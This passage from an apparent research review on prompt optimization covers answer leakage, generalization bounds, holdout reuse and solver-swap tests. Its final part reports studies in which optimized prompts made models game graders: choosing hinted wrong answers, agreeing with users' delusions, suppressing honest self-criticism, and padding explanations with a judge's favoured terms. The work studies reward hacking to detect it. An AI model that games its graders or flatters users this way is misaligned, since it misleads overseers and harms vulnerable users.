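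An extreme case comes from *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which applied GEPA to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work at a command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It contains lessons labelled with the names of individual tasks, including exact file paths, error messages and the output the checking program tests for. An agent that meets one of these tasks again can follow its lesson, but most of what the lesson says is useless for any other task.

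*P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, argues that its prompts don't leak answers. In one run, the writer read fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard questions, so copied answers can't explain progress on the rest. The paper also argues that a prompt can't pass on individual answers, because the system never matches prompts to questions by content. That doesn't follow, because a prompt can list several questions with their answers, as the HotpotQA prompt does, and leave the solver to find the one that applies. The best evidence in the paper is its results on AIME 2024 and 2025, which the search didn't use. Without an optimized prompt, the trained model beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning by 21.5 and 11.0 points.

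Searching prompts for copied text is a weak check. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) looked for eight-word sequences shared with benchmark questions and found none in 16 of 19 prompts. But a prompt could pass this search and still contain a short answer, such as "Al Ewing" or the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

### Four hundred bits

Suppose a search judges its prompts on 200 validation questions with four options each. At two bits per answer, all 200 take 400 bits.

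*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a study of how much an agent's notes can hold, puts the upper limit at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. At that density, 24 tokens would be enough for all 200 answers. No solver could read such a dense code without training, but a plain string of 200 letters takes a few hundred tokens at most. If the questions are numbered, the solver can count along the string to the right letter. If they aren't, each letter needs a keyword, as in "Zipcar: C". At five tokens per entry, that list would take 1,000 tokens. The study's two plain-language formats use about twenty tokens per item, which would bring the total to 4,000. Agrawal and colleagues gave their models room for 16,384 tokens.

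*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of question-and-answer pairs a model can memorise through its prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A prompt of several hundred words, like many of GEPA's, still has room for dozens of answers alongside its general advice.

A high score on questions that the writer has read is therefore weak evidence of insight, even when the same prompt serves all of them. In one application, Agrawal and colleagues wanted fast code for a fixed list of computing tasks, so they deliberately let GEPA "overfit" the list by putting all of it in both the training and the validation set. This makes sense when the aim is to solve those tasks, but the scores don't show how well the prompt would work on others.

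### A bound on the gap

How far can a prompt's score on the questions used in the search differ from its score on new ones? Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, answered this with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee from statistical learning theory. Let n be the number of questions used, and let P(prompt) be the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible prompt satisfies

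true error − training error ≤ √[ (−log P(prompt) + log(2√n / δ)) / (2n) ]

The version that Akinwande and colleagues use has slightly larger constants.

Most of the formula follows from a simple argument. For one prompt chosen in advance, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. A search chooses its prompt after seeing the scores, so the guarantee has to cover all prompts at once. We therefore divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the prompts in proportion to their probabilities. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ × P(prompt) and solving for ε gives the bound above, with log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n / δ). With the slightly larger log(2√n / δ), the bound also covers methods that choose at random among several prompts.

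The quantity −log P(prompt) measures the prompt's information content in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. For a prompt of 150 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound with 10,000 questions is √(158.3 / 20,000), or about 0.09, so the true error is at most nine points above the training error. With 200 questions, the bound is √(156.3 / 400), or about 0.63, which is too loose to be of much use.

Storage capacity helps explain the difference. A prompt of 150 nats holds 216 bits, enough for 108 answers to four-choice questions. That is about 1% of 10,000 questions but more than half of 200. The bound allows more than 1% because a search might also find a rule that, by chance, scores slightly higher across the whole set than it would on new questions. Gaining points this way takes less information per point than storing whole answers.

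The bound is quite close to the truth for a prompt that memorises every answer. If the answers to 200 four-choice questions are random, a prompt that encodes them all needs 400 bits on average, or 277 nats. Its training error is 0, and its error on new questions is 0.75 because the solver can only guess. The bound on that error is 0.84.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short texts. Their search built a text for each category one token at a time, always adding the token that most reduced the training error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the best result had a training error of 2.3%, a test error of 2.8% and a guaranteed maximum of 6.3%. When they gave some training pictures random labels, the training accuracy fell along with the test accuracy, which means the prompts couldn't memorise the false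 labels. This is expected, because ten texts of five tokens each hold at most 780 bits, while the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures contain about 166,000.

With only 20 pictures per category, the gap between training error (2.0%) and test error (13.8%) was much larger, and the guarantee weakened to 63.4%.

### What the bound assumes, and why natural wording helps

The guarantee requires that the questions in the search and the new ones come independently from the same source. According to *TextReg*, optimized prompts can get worse on harder variants of the questions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The language model that supplies P must also be fixed before the search, without access to the questions. If the training questions were in its context, a list of their answers would have a high probability under P.

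Akinwande and colleagues stress that the bound also requires a solver that has not trained on the questions. If it has, the training score partly reflects what its weights already contain, which the prompt's length does not limit. They couldn't check this for CLIP because its training data is not public. Even when all the conditions hold, the bound concerns only whether a score carries over to new questions, so it doesn't distinguish an insight from a formatting instruction.

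Natural wording helps because a language model gives it a higher probability, which makes −log P smaller. There are far fewer plausible sentences about a task than possible strings of tokens, so a search limited to plausible sentences is less likely to find one that fits the training questions by luck. The −log P term works like the prior in Christiano's scheme, in which each answer added to the text makes the text less probable.

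Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, point out that the 2023 approach gives no useful guarantee with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They build on it by first giving the language model a description of the task, which lowers the prompt's negative log-probability. For "Does this input contain hate speech?", that figure is 39.6 nats with no description and 26.9 after a sentence explaining that a prompt for detecting hate speech follows.

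They then searched for prompts that would help Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using at most 160 examples per prompt. A search for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question that lists race, religion and other characteristics, with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. A search that also rewarded natural wording produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%). The guaranteed maximum error for this prompt was 46.8%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. This is one small experiment, but the result fits the theory.

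The table applies the formula above to these two prompts and two longer ones, with δ = 0.05. The last row assumes a long prompt has the same number of nats per word as the 30-word question, about 2.8.

| Prompt | Nats | Largest gap, 200 questions | Largest gap, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| The 30-word question | 83 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| About 55 words | 150 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
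| About 600 words | 1,700 | No limit | 0.29 |

GEPA often produces prompts of several hundred words, and the HotpotQA system uses four prompts. The search would need about 85,000 questions to guarantee a gap below ten points for a single 600-word prompt, but it had 300 for validation. The bound therefore can't explain why GEPA's prompts do well on new questions, and it doesn't guarantee that the next prompt will.

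Content can also be hidden in natural wording. A natural text of 150 nats can still carry 216 bits, though it needs more words. When Akinwande and colleagues added the language model's probability to their search, the bounds tightened but the prompts hardly became more coherent.

### Scoring on the same questions again and again

GEPA never gives its writer the validation questions, so the writer can't copy their answers. But the search has access to every surviving prompt's scores on those questions, and scores alone can reveal a lot.

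Someone who knows nothing about a set of 200 yes-or-no questions can still score about 87% on them if they can submit answers repeatedly and learn the total score each time. They submit 400 sets of random answers, then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which is about half of them. The sets are now right about 52.8% of the time on average, and taking the majority answer on each question raises the score to about 87%. On new questions, the same person would average 50%.

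Organisers of machine learning competitions face this problem because entrants can submit repeatedly and see their place on a leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Entrants then learn almost nothing from random submissions, because the leaderboard hides small differences in score.

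*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a more general method called Thresholdout. The analyst accesses the held-out data only through Thresholdout, which compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The noise keeps any single held-out item from having much influence on the answers, so the analyst can't learn the items one by one.

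When an optimizer makes thousands of calls, how often the held-out scores influence the search matters more than the number of calls. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, GEPA made 6,871 attempts. It rewrote a prompt 64 times, using six training attempts each time, and the remaining 6,500 or so attempts went to about 21 passes through the validation set. So it chose among roughly 20 prompts, which is far less dangerous than making thousands of independent submissions.

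Choosing the prompt with the highest score still overstates its accuracy. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score among them on 300 questions will be about five points too high on average. On AIME, with 45 validation problems, nearly 30 passes and an accuracy around 30%, the excess is about 14 points. These figures assume that the scores vary independently. Prompts from one search share much of their wording and are tested on the same questions, so the real excess is probably smaller. GEPA also uses the result on each validation question to decide which prompts to revise, which reveals more about the validation set than an average score does. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout, as described, covers that use.

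Measured losses are similar in size. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 17 optimized prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer test question right.

*GEPA is Better Than You Think*, a blog post, criticises GEPA for choosing its final prompt on the same questions that guided the search, and proposes using a separate set. A separate set removes one source of inflated scores, but the post's split leaves only 30 maths problems for the final choice. A score on 30 problems typically varies by eight or nine points by chance, which makes the choice less reliable.

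Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by scoring one finished prompt, once, on questions that played no part in the search. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, with no correction for the prompt's length. With 300 fresh questions, the true error is at most seven points above the measured one, with 95% confidence, even for a prompt of 600 words. Agrawal and colleagues measured their gains on separate test questions of this kind, so those gains are much better evidence than any validation score. Researchers lose this protection if they adjust their method after seeing the test score and then reuse the same questions. It was already weaker in the HiLL experiments, where the researchers used benchmark scores to choose which version of each solver to report.

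## Gains that belong to one solver

Researchers usually test a finished prompt on the solver that guided the search, so even a test on fresh questions can't show whether the prompt would help any other model. They can also try the prompt on a different solver, but the result is hard to interpret.

### Thirty-two tokens from a small model

In *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning on maths problems or only pushes the model towards a kind of solution that already worked best. The first few tokens often determine the kind of solution. One that opens with "## Step 1: To find" continues step by step, and one that opens with "def solve():" becomes a program.

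Prefix-RL therefore optimizes only the opening of the solution. A writer with about a billion parameters reads the question and writes the first 32 tokens, and a much larger solver with frozen weights continues from there. A program checks the final answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the writer.

With these openings, Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 74.4% on MATH-500 and from 23.0% to 25.8% on AIME. A compressed version of Llama-70B rose from 62.0% to 67.8% on MATH-500 and from 32.8% to 49.1% on AIME. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because the writer has no access to the answers and is probably too small to work out many of the AIME ones itself.

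A simpler method, Prefix Clustering, gives stronger evidence because it uses one opening for every question. According to a summary of *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, the method samples solutions from the solver, groups their first 16 tokens into five or six clusters, and keeps the candidate opening with the highest accuracy on the training questions. This opening raised Llama-70B's AIME score by 15.2 points, nearly as much as the 16.3 points from the trained writer. A shared opening can't leak the answers to new questions, and this one came from the solver's own output, so it can hardly have taught the solver anything. Most of the AIME gain therefore probably comes from steering.

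On Qwen-7B, the fixed opening lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.4% to 59.4%, although the trained writer had raised it. Qwen apparently needs different openings for different questions.

The slides for the paper attribute "much" of reinforcement learning's gain in maths to selecting good strategies that the model already had. In the abstract, Rocha Filho and colleagues claim this only for "at least some of the gains". The experiments support this weaker claim better. They show how much steering can achieve, but ordinary reinforcement learning could reach a similar score partly by other means.

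### How much of a gain is steering

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured the contribution of the opening more directly. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained to continue text but not further trained as an assistant. On 120 AIME problems, it answered correctly in 10.0% of attempts, and a version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 19.3%. The trained version consistently opened with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin with that word and continue on its own, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

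In another experiment, both models read the solution so far at every step. The base model wrote every token except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models preferred different next tokens. There, the researchers used the trained model's token. This reached 18.4%, recovering nine tenths of the gain. Using the base model's preferred token at those positions gave only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on particular choices made during the solution, which a fixed opening can't supply.

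*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that the opening of a response has a much larger effect. Starting with two fixed tokens raised the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on MATH-500, compared with 75% for its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 10% to 30%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 27%.

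The two studies differed in model size and training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps on 7,500 problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept a checkpoint from step 460 of training on a different set of problems. If training produced little gain, an opening can account for a large share of it, so each percentage applies to a particular run, not to reinforcement learning in general.

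Another way to recognise steering is to give the solver repeated attempts. Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the two-token opening, and 95.4% with it. The model could already solve nearly all the problems that the opening helped with, and the opening made it succeed more regularly. Some of this ability may be memory of the test itself. The evidence is less clear on harder problems. With the opening, the share of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-14B solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 38% to 62%. Either the opening did more than bring out an existing ability, or 16 unaided attempts were too few to reveal that ability.

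Reinforcement learning has some effects that no opening can produce. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to answer maths problems almost immediately, with the answer's format already supplied. Reinforcement learning still added about 5.5 points. It added 9.7 points in a mental arithmetic test where a larger model wrote only a number. These gains, which the paper separates from changes in format or length, come from changed weights, so a writer cannot obtain them from a frozen solver.

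### "Okay", "Chicken" and openings chosen at random

The two tokens that helped Olmo are a full stop with a blank line after it, and the word "Okay". To find them, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to write on its own. For each one, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. The search used no reference answers, and every test question got the same opening.

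The word "okay" contains no advice about mathematics, but it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's training data. To test whether this association mattered, the researchers started from an intermediate version of the model and ran a shortened version of that stage twice, once with the original data and once with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout.

After training on the original data, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 with the opening "Chicken". On one problem, it ignored the question and invented another about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited data, it scored 37.2% with the same opening, almost the same as the 38.3% it scored with "Okay". Both scores are well below the 78% of the released model, which had ten times as much training in that stage.

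Instructions can work the same way. In a separate run, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17%, up from 6%, and "Think step by step" gave 15%. A reader would have no idea why "Think duck duck goose" helped, and might be wrong about why "Think step by step" did, even though the reason would seem obvious.

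This complicates the case for readable prompts. When Wang and colleagues used GEPA to search for openings, it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully." for Olmo. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 67.0%, less than the 77.9% from the two tokens. For Qwen3-14B, it produced 64 tokens about structure, principles and checking, which gave 79.3%, compared with 86.6% for "Alright," alone. They ran GEPA only once for each model. But the long opening also begins with "Alright,", and the one for Olmo begins with a blank line. A full stop and a blank line alone take Olmo to 76.6%, so the sensible-sounding advice may have contributed little, or even lowered accuracy.

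Meaningless text doesn't help in general. Olmo scored between 27% and 42% with five openings of two random tokens, about the same as with no opening or worse. Five random tokens placed after the full stop and blank line gave between 33% and 47%, far below the score with the blank line alone. An unreadable prefix helps only if it uses an association the solver has already learned, and a search can find such associations that nobody knows exist.

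Other models may share these associations, and the unreadable prompts in *Prompts have evil twins* do transfer to several models. But a plain English word can help some solvers and harm others.

### The same word on other solvers

Wang and colleagues tried "Okay" on several models, which is in effect a solver-swap test. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500. The instructions and line breaks differed between some rows, so the meaningful comparisons are within rows.

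| Solver | No opening | Opening with "Okay" |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2 | 77.9 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8 | 85.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3 | 47 |
| Qwen3-14B assistant, reasoning mode off | 87.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B assistant, reasoning mode on | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shown four worked examples | 18.7 | 15.3 |

Someone who found the opening with Olmo-3-7B would also see large gains on Olmo-3-32B, which is bigger, and on SmolLM3, which comes from another developer. Those gains don't show that the text has general value, because the gain disappears on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SmolLM3's training examples of reasoning also begin with "Okay", so switching to these models changed the size and developer but kept the association between that word and reasoning.

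The "Chicken" experiment is the cleanest swap in this work because its two solvers share their design, starting weights and order of training data, and differ only in the edited words. With only that difference, one solver reached 2.4% accuracy and the other 37.2%. A model family name is therefore a poor guide to how different two solvers are. Their training data would be a better guide if developers published it more often.

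Gains can also fail to transfer between models in the same family. For the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, one search found openings with the word "To" that raised accuracy by 22 and 16 points. In the assistant versions of the same models, these openings gave no gain with reasoning mode off. With it on, they cut accuracy by 10 and 7 points and shortened responses to about a third of their usual length.

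### Advice written for one model and given to another

Prefix-RL and the two tokens mostly steer the solver. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where the solver might lack knowledge. Their writer is a small open model that reads each task and gives advice in plain language. The solver is a commercial model whose weights the researchers can't see or change. The writer learns through GRPO from the score of the solver's final output. Training with the strongest solvers would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the writer with cheap ones and then gave its advice to stronger ones.

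One task is to calculate a person's tax from a profile and the filing instructions. Another is to translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. Translations are scored with chrF, which measures how closely their characters match a reference translation. In a third task, an agent fixes bugs in a software library, and the aim is to take fewer steps while fixing at least as many bugs.

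| Task and measure | Solver | Alone | With trained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| Tax, % correct | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Kalamang, chrF | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Bug fixing, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
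| Bug fixing, average steps | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Bug fixing, average steps | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Every solver improved, including those from other companies, so the advice doesn't just exploit a quirk of the solver used in training. Asawa and colleagues write that an advisor naturally helps its original student most. Their tax results are an exception, since GPT-5.2 gained 18.4 points and the original student, GPT-4.1 mini, gained 12.0. There were only 25 test cases, so the difference between these gains could be luck. The solver also gets a second attempt in this task, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement, because advice from the untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini to 52.0%.

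The bug-fixing advice looks like reusable knowledge. Before training, the writer produced long, partly speculative plans. In the example from after training, it gave one command that searches the code for the name mentioned in the bug report. Other agents can use such advice, and it applies to many bugs, though training and testing used a single library.

The Kalamang results are more ambiguous. The three solvers score between 33.1 and 46.2 alone, and between 45 and 48 with advice. One would expect this if the advice supplied word meanings and grammar that the weaker solvers lacked, but also if the writer produced its own translation and the solvers largely copied it. The writer could do that, since Qwen2.5 7B reached 42.4 when the researchers trained it to translate directly, and they did not restrict the form of the advice. A translation in the advice would be a leak by the definition used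 for maths hints, and a leak can help any solver.

In another task, the solver writes reviews for named users, without knowing what length each user wants. The writer learns these preferences from the rewards. For a user called Matei, who wants ten words, the writer advised 500 to 600 words before training and "about 8-10 words" afterward. The writer had trained with GPT-4o mini, but its advice also raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward from 0.43 to 0.84 out of 1. The advice about Matei states exactly what the reward measures, but it isn't a leak in the harmful sense, because his preference is what the task is about and applies to every later review.

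On MATH-500, the same method gave GPT-4o mini no significant gain, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that the writer had nothing to teach it. The result also fits the previous table, where an opening that helps base models adds little to solvers that later training has already steered. A well-trained solver is therefore useful for a swap, because a gain that survives on it is less likely to come from steering.

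### Choosing the solvers and reading the result

In a solver-swap test, the experimenter fixes the prefixes, then measures every solver's score with and without them. Searching for new prefixes for each solver would instead test whether the method works on that solver. At least one solver should have a different developer and, as far as anyone can tell, different training data. A second model size from the same family is easy to add but is weak evidence by itself.

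A gain that persists when the solver is swapped, as RLAD's did with o4-mini, is evidence against both a solver quirk and a private code. It is not evidence against a leak, so the test also needs a leak filter. It is only weak evidence against steering when the solvers may have learned from similar synthetic reasoning.

A drop in the gain is at least as hard to interpret, because the new solver may be too strong to need the help. On Kalamang, the gain shrank from 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 1.6 for GPT-5, which Asawa and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-5 having less room to improve. A rough check is to divide each gain by the distance to the human expert's score of 51.6. By that measure, the advice closed 69% of the gap for GPT-4o mini, 43% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 30% for GPT-5, so having less room to improve explains only part of the drop.

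The new solver may also be too weak. "Drop perpendiculars from C and D" is sound advice for a trapezoid, but a model that can't solve the resulting equations will still get the length wrong. Hints written by people can help identify this case. If a good human hint raises the first solver's accuracy by 40 points and the second's by only 10, then the same drop in gain for the trained writer's hints is due more to the second solver than to the hints. If the writer's hints don't improve the second solver's accuracy at all, a quirk becomes a more plausible explanation.

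The solver's instructions also affect the measured gain. With one set of instructions, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses contained no answer that the grader could find, so almost any prefix would have seemed useless. After reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-32B gained nothing from the prefix "Okay" under the instructions used in its training, but 38 points under different ones. An experimenter should therefore try more than one set of instructions before attributing the result to the text.

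Searches with different solvers can also select different texts by chance, so a difference doesn't by itself show that a solver has a quirk. *cs2881r optimizing prompts with reinforcement learning*, a post about a student project, describes a search for personas that improve truthful answers. It selected "a ruthless efficiency expert" for an 8B model, "a first-principles thinker" for a 70B model and someone "obsessed with clarity and simplicity" for a 405B model. The students concluded that their set-up was not sensitive enough to the differences between prompts. The choices may therefore have been largely chance, even though it's easy to invent a reason for each match.

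A more informative design trains one writer with solver A and another with solver B, then tests both writers on both solvers. Let G(A,B) be the gain on solver B from the writer trained with A. The average advantage of matching the writer to its solver is

½ × [G(A,A) + G(B,B) − G(A,B) − G(B,A)]

Here is an invented example, with gains in points:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer trained with A | 30 | 10 |
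| Writer trained with B | 27 | 11 |

Both writers' texts help solver A far more than solver B, so A simply benefits more from this kind of help. The first row alone is misleading because it suggests that two thirds of the gain belongs to A. The matching advantage is (30 + 11 − 10 − 27)/2, or 2 points.

The GEPA experiments fill three of the four cells. They don't measure how much GPT-4.1 Mini's prompts would help Qwen3 8B. The matching advantage would be 1.6 points if those prompts helped Qwen3 8B as much as its own did, and about 6.5 if they didn't help at all.

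## Gains that come from fooling the grader

A swap test usually changes the solver but keeps the same grader. If a prefix makes solvers present their answers in a way the grader overrates, the score can rise on fresh questions and with new solvers even though the answers are no better or even worse.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a contract-checking system. One model searched for a better prompt for the checking model, and another graded the checker's explanations against those of human reviewers. One new prompt required the checker to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of the grader's favoured terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the checker identified defects no more precisely than before.

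### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that a search or a training run optimizes, and the true reward is the score that measures what its designers wanted. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap between them as

g = average proxy reward − average true reward

with both on the same scale. A lenient grader overrates answers even without a prefix, so the useful quantity is how much the prefix changes the gap:

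change in g = gain in proxy reward − gain in true reward

Suppose a prefix raises the proxy reward from 0.50 to 0.70 and the true reward from 0.40 to 0.45. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25, so 0.15 of the apparent gain of 0.20 is false. The gap would also grow by 0.15 if the proxy reward rose by 0.05 and the true reward fell by 0.10, but then the prefix would have done harm. Wahi therefore wants researchers to report both rewards as well as the gap. Researchers can't observe the true reward directly, so they approximate it with better tests, experts or a stronger grader, all of which make errors.

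Only some grading errors can produce a false gain. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic grading, separate random errors from errors that depend on some feature of the answer. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, however the answers look. If the solver is right with probability p, then

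measured score = a + (1 − a − b) × p

If a grader's errors are random, a prefix can raise the average score only by raising the share of right answers. One model grader in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If those errors were random, a true gain of ten points would appear as a gain of five.

If the prefix changes how the answers look, the grader may also accept a larger share of the wrong ones. With the share of correct answers (p) fixed at 40%, raising the share of wrong answers accepted (a) from 33.6% to 50% lifts the measured score from 53.7% to 63.5%, a gain of about ten points with no additional correct answers.

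### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with known flaws in the proxy reward, so that they could measure both the proxy reward and the true one. The solver was Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used GEPA to search for the solver's system prompt, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus writing the prompts. For comparison, they trained the same solver on the same proxy rewards with reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

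Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from a test of general knowledge. Half come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a user's opinion, a black square beside one option, or a made-up program for checking answers. The proxy reward goes to the hinted answer when there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always goes to the correct answer.

In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks about a delusion, such as that someone has planted a listening device in their body. Summaries of earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. For sceptical users, both rewards favour responses that show empathy, offer a realistic explanation, note the lack of evidence, teach relevant facts and suggest talking to a person. For trusting users, the proxy reward instead measures how fully the response agrees with the delusion.

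In Word Chain, the solver has to connect two words through set phrases, as "fast food" connects FAST and FOOD. It must also list reasons why each link might be invalid. GPT-5-mini grades the whole response. A valid chain of two words scores 1, each further word subtracts 0.1, and any invalid link reduces the score to zero. Honest self-criticism can therefore lower the score by drawing attention to a weak link. The true reward is the average of two scores. The first is GPT-5-mini's grade for the chain and its phrases with all commentary removed. The second is 1 if the response contains criticism that the solver doesn't immediately take back, and 0 otherwise.

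Only Word Chain involves fooling a grader in the strict sense. In the other two tasks, the grader works as designed, but its designers deliberately made it measure the wrong thing.

The table shows the highest-scoring prompts for Word Chain, Targeted Sycophancy and one type of hint. The hacking rate is the share of responses that exploit the flaw, among questions where that is possible.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
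|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, black square | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

On half of the questions, the solver with the black-square prompt chose the marked option every time, which earned full proxy reward and no true reward. On the other half, it was right 78% of the time. The average proxy reward is therefore (1 + 0.78)/2 = 0.89, and the average true reward is (0 + 0.78)/2 = 0.39.

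In Word Chain, more than a third of the grader's score came from the solver's remarks about its own work. Because 92% of the responses lacked real self-criticism, the self-criticism part of the true reward averaged 0.08. For the total to be 0.24, the chains alone must have averaged about 0.40, but the same grader gave 0.63 when it could also read the remarks. The prompt had instructed the solver to call every link valid and never express doubt.

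### How often the prompts described the hack

For each response containing a hack, Biddulph and Carroll then asked GPT-5 whether the strategy was stated in the solver's prompt, if that prompt had been optimized, or in the reasoning the solver wrote before answering, if it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

Among solvers that hacked often, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did on all three tasks. The gap was largest on Word Chain, where prompts from runs that asked for hacks described the strategy in 93% of cases and the trained models' reasoning did so in 1%. On Targeted Sycophancy, the reasoning of models with hacking rates above 80% stated the strategy in 45% of cases. This figure depends heavily on the judge, and the researchers estimate that it would be about 75% with Claude Opus 5 instead of GPT-5, still below the rate for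 prompts. On Hinted MMLU, 603 of 632 prompts described the hack, but the gap was smaller because the solver often mentioned the hints even before training.

For each task, two people also labelled samples of 15 prompts and 15 pieces of reasoning from cases where the solver had hacked. The table shows how many each person judged to describe the hack.

| Task | Prompts (of 15) | Reasoning (of 15) |
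|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 15 and 15 | 12 and 11 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 11 and 11 | 1 and 4 |
| Word Chain | 8 and 7 | 0 and 0 |

The two people agreed with the judge on 88% of labels across all the checks. These samples are small, and the researchers drew them to test the judge, but the human labels still point in the same direction as the main results without relying on a model.

The choice of tasks favours the prompts, because all three hacks are simple enough for a trained model to carry out without writing any reasoning about them. For complex hacks that require reasoning, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to reveal about as much as the reasoning does, but not necessarily more.

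Three of the four versions of the search explicitly asked the writer to look for reward hacks, so descriptions of hacks in those prompts are weaker evidence that prompts reveal hacks without being asked to. On Hinted MMLU, prompts described the hack about as often without the request as with it. On each of the other tasks, only one run without the request reached a hacking rate above 60%. In that run on Word Chain, the prompts described the hack in 32% of cases, compared with 93% with the request and 1% for reasoning. The evidence for unrequested descriptions therefore comes mostly from Hinted MMLU.

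The researchers added the request because the writers seemed reluctant to propose hacks, probably due to their safety training. That reluctance offers some protection in an ordinary prompt search, but a writer trained only on the solver's score might lose both the reluctance and the habit of explaining its strategy in plain English.

The solver also doesn't always use a hack that its system prompt describes. On Hinted MMLU, 30 of the 56 prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less still described the hack. Most of those 30 concerned a hint presented as the solver's own earlier answer. The user's message asked the solver not to anchor on that answer, and the solver didn't reliably follow the system prompt over this request. When the researchers deleted the request, the average reward with one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

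### Editing the hack out

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether deleting the hack from a prompt works. They used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor and gave it a description of what to remove. Its edits generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate, and raised the true reward.

A successful edit should lower the proxy reward here. If an edit stopped all hacking with the black-square prompt and the solver stayed at 78% accuracy, the true reward would double to 0.78. The proxy reward would drop from 0.89 to between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on how often the solver's mistakes happened to match the hint. Anyone who chose between the two prompts by proxy reward would therefore keep the unedited one, which has the lower true reward.

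For Word Chain, the averages across runs were as follows.

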